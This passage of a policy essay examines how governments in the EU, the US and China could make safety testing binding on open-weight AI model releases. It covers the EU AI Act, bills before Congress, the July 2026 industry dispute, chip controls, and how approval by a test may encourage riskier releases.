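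Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek announced their measures within six weeks, between 23 October and 3 December. They are unlikely to have made similar discoveries about their own models so close together by chance. They may have copied one another, which would mean that competition can spread a precaution as well as discourage it, at least when the precaution requires little sacrifice. They may also have responded to the same events, including Black October and Beijing's proposed export rules. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft rules cover 23 AI technologies. They came too late to shape the training of K3.1 Pro, but DeepSeek had almost seven weeks to take them into account.

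## Whether governments can make safety evidence binding

DeepSeek wrote the safety conditions in its release policy, and it can rewrite them if a rival makes them costly. A law would be harder to escape. In the decision rule, a developer publishes if *V*, the value of publishing, exceeds *wR*, the weighted harm. Suppose a law sets a penalty *F* for publishing a model that failed a safety test, and the developer puts the chance of enforcement at *p*. It then publishes only if

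*V* > *wR* + *pF*.

Without such a law, a developer with *V* = 12 and *wR* = 10 publishes the model. If *F* is 20 and *p* is 0.5, the right-hand side rises to 20 and the developer withholds it, unless competition adds more than 8 to *V*. If *p* is only 0.05, the right-hand side is 11 and the developer still publishes. For a foreign company with no staff or property in the country, *p* may be close to zero.

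### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers must document their models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes the weights under a genuinely free licence, along with the model's architecture and instructions for use, can skip the documentation but still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

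This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a hundred times the figure the Commission uses to identify a general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The developer must also test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents.

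European law requires safety evidence for the strongest open-weight models, but it doesn't set a score they must reach or require the European Commission's permission to publish them. A developer can judge the remaining risk acceptable and publish the weights, and the Commission can dispute that judgment later.

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand access to a model, require changes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed other parts of the Act but not these powers. The Office prefers to start with informal talks, but in serious cases it can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. That would end access to a hosted model, but it would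 only remove the official download of an open-weight one.

Developers can also contest the systemic-risk label. A company whose model crosses the threshold may argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. An open-weight developer several months behind the closed companies can easily make this argument. The argument gets stronger whenever a closed company pulls further ahead, even though the open-weight model is as dangerous as before. Comparisons of marginal risk have the same weakness, because they also judge a model relative to others.

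The rules also have little effect on people who alter a published model. Someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the work uses more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's refusals requires a tiny fraction of that.

### US policy since 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being, in a report President Biden had requested by executive order. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence of risk and stay ready to act if the danger grew. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable US framework specifically for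 open weights.

The government's test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was the kind of monitoring the NTIA had in mind. It produced useful evidence four days before the weights came out, but no rule attached any consequence to the result.

A month earlier, the US government had acted much more forcefully against two closed models. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. It couldn't have cut off access this way if it had already published the weights.

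A June executive order also set up government testing of powerful models before release. The testing is voluntary and excludes open-weight models, whose release is irreversible. In *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) reported for the Wall Street Journal in August that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, and in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) regards the arrangement as licensing in practice. Outsiders know of the exemption only from press reports, because the administration had not published the framework by mid-October. Hess (2026) wrote in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that it had no plans to.

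The exemption does little harm while American open-weight models trail Chinese ones, and it helps American companies catch up. It would matter a great deal if an American company decided to publish a model as capable as the best closed ones. The company could then avoid the review by publishing the weights, even though that release, unlike other kinds, can't be undone.

California's SB 53, a binding law, took effect in January 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, a developer must publish a report before releasing a frontier model, including the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. The law does not forbid the release even if those assessments find serious risks.

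### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law as of 4 December.

| Bill | Who would test models | What a release would require |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval |
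| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards, though the government could block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Meeting government safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues mention no special treatment of open weights in any of the three. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention open weights either. If posting weights counts as releasing a model, the power to block would cover it. Whether open weights are covered will therefore depend heavily on the definitions and size thresholds in the final texts. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), an official summary of an earlier version, lists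 thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. A small company that publishes a strong model could fall below such thresholds.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This could deter publication more than any test, because a developer can't supervise downloaded copies. The deterrent effect would depend largely on whether the developer remained liable after someone else retrained the model.

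Most of the SAFE AI Act's requirements would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. The UK's AI Security Institute expects that during 2027, open-weight models will match the best closed models of December 2026. Models at that level would therefore probably be public before the requirements applied. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but for open-weight models it would be useful only if officials learned of the danger before the weights were published.

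Senate negotiators were discussing a separate bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the tests. In a letter to Senate leaders that month, campaign groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked for mandatory standards and independent audits, arguing that companies set the limits of their own voluntary commitments.

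### Chinese rules

China regulates AI services under its Interim Measures of 2023, which apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the Measures deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for dangerous abilities. Their survey dates from July 2025, and China may have added requirements since.

China's proposed ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious code could have more effect on open weights. If China adopts the ban and treats worldwide downloads as exports, a hacking test could determine whether Moonshot or DeepSeek may publish a model. China can enforce such a rule against the leading open-weight developers far more easily than the US or the EU can. It could also cite safety while using the rule to keep useful technology from foreigners.

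### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 set off a public argument about regulation. American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the administration had also weighed sanctions. The industry replied with the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The version that NVIDIA published on 24 July 2026 had 25 signatories, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August.

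The letter's signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that altered copies are hard to trace. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. They also argue that outsiders can find faults in open models, while closed models can fail in ways nobody outside the company detects. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms".

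Good evidence supports part of the letter's argument. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* notes that GLM-5.2 reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions after the break-in at Hugging Face, when American closed models had refused to help. The researchers who found the failures in the TAR safeguard also needed its weights. But the letter's comparison with open-source software is weaker for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't want to install a fix. Waiting for demonstrated harm is also riskier for weights than for a product its maker can withdraw.

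Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply three days after the letter, writing that Anthropic had never called for a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He thought a ban on use by American businesses would not reach the people he worried about, since criminals are unlikely to operate as legitimate companies. He asked instead for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks.

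Amodei also disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. He wanted testing before release to settle such questions. Tests can measure how much a model helps someone design a pathogen or find a software flaw, but they can't fully settle whether attackers or defenders benefit more, because that also depends on how fast hospitals and software companies respond.

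Despite their quarrel, both sides opposed a ban and wanted targeted legal measures against illegitimate copying of closed models. The letter doesn't mention mandatory testing, so a company could have signed it and also supported Amodei's proposal.

Both sides also had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and the White House has accused Moonshot of copying one of them. The investor Bill Gurley attributed Anthropic's refusal to its commercial strategy. Among the signatories, Nvidia sells chips that run open models, cloud companies rent out computers to run them, and many start-ups save money by using them. Google and OpenAI are harder to assign to either side, since they signed a few days late and still make money from closed models.

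The Next Web points out that Anthropic had earlier made a similar argument in its own defense, which most of its critics overlooked. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company objected that the same capability was widely available elsewhere and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web also gives a fair answer, that Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model it could still control, while publishing weights gives up that control.

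In October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. If he is right, the bill Anthropic proposed in private was looser than the strict testing it had asked for in public.

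### Rules that stop at the border

A national testing law does not bind a foreign developer whose weights anyone can download. If an American law had blocked Amazon's Ergo in December 2026, American users would have lost a domestic alternative to Kimi K3.1 Pro, but attackers would have lost very little because Kimi scored higher and had already been public for 27 days.

A national rule achieves more when the domestic model is ahead. If an American company wanted to publish a model six months ahead of every open-weight rival, blocking it would delay public access to weights that capable by up to six months. At hacking, open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months, so an American rule alone could gain roughly that much time at most. Defenders could use those months to find and fix software flaws. The delay would help much less in biology if Amodei is right that defences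 take years.

The EU tries to apply its rules to foreign developers by counting a download as placing a model on the European market. A Chinese developer of a systemic-risk model therefore has the same duties as a French one. A company with European customers has a reason to comply, but one that only posts files online may decide that the Commission is unlikely to collect a fine.

Amodei accepted that testing would be effective only if it were global and included the Chinese government. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too. Hacking is a less promising subject for agreement, because governments hack one another and each would be reluctant to reveal what its best models can do. Even allies may have trouble sharing tests. Conner asks whether the American framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

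Governments can do some testing without an agreement, as the British and American evaluators did with Kimi K3. But the evaluators could test it before the weights came out only because Moonshot launched the hosted service first, and they had no power to delay the release of the weights.

*Chip controls.* Amodei also wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling. He argued that Chinese companies can't build models more powerful than American ones without American chips. Such controls would slow foreign developers without their consent. But Moonshot came close to the American frontier while controls were in force, and the White House says it used banned chips to do so. Enforcement is disputed in Congress, where lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December about chips allegedly diverted to China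 through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion.

Chip controls also apply regardless of safety evidence. A Chinese company that tests its models carefully loses the same access as one that tests nothing, so the controls give neither company a reason to test.

*Limits on distillation.* Distillation saves computing power, and Amodei argued that it brings Chinese developers within months of the American frontier despite the shortage of chips. He wanted the government to deter industrial-scale distillation. The industry letter defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique and warns against sweeping restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that critics consider Anthropic poorly placed to make this case, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. Limits also face a practical problem, because a company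 copying a model can spread its requests over many accounts, each of which may look like an ordinary customer's.

Chip controls and limits on distillation could still make a national testing law more useful. If they widened foreign developers' lag from six months to twelve, blocking a dangerous domestic release would protect people for twice as long. But neither measure would make a foreign developer accept an unfavourable test result. Only the developer's own government could readily do that, either alone or by enforcing an international agreement.

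### When a passed test becomes permission

A testing requirement can stop releases, but it also defines what a developer must do to be allowed to publish, so it could create an official version of the licensing effect.

American companies don't currently need permission to publish weights, so a law like the MONITOR Act would directly prevent some releases, though any test that some models pass would allow more releases than a ban. The law would lead to more releases than there are now only if passing the test persuaded a hesitant company to publish. That could happen if the company's lawyers treated approval as protection against lawsuits, or its executives expected approval to deflect criticism.

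Some proposals would strengthen this incentive. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls for a safe harbour for American open weights. A safe harbour normally protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions. This would reduce the legal risk of publishing, so a developer might release a model it had previously considered slightly too risky.

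Suppose companies have ten models and would publish six without a testing law. The law blocks two of the six, but companies publish two of the four they had held back because those models pass the test. Companies still publish six models in total. If each blocked model would have done 10 units of harm and each added model does 3, total harm falls by 14 units. If the test is poor, so that each blocked model would have done 5 units of harm and each added model does 12, total harm rises by 14 units. The second outcome is a real possibility because the added models' own developers had been reluctant to publish them.

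The quality of the test matters more than whether a law requires one. A useful test for open weights would include malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss did, and the regulator would have to set the failing score in advance. If the regulator tested only the hosted version, it would be relying on safeguards that anyone who downloads the weights can remove.

Such tests need skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a proposed requirement for government testing by CAISI, the American evaluation centre, would be only as binding as the agency's capacity allowed. An agency with a long queue would face pressure either to delay every release or to approve models after a quick check. The institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because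 there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

Regulators can usually correct a mistaken approval, for example by suspending a medicine or grounding an aircraft when new evidence appears. They could not do the same with published weights, so they would need a larger margin of safety before approving a release.
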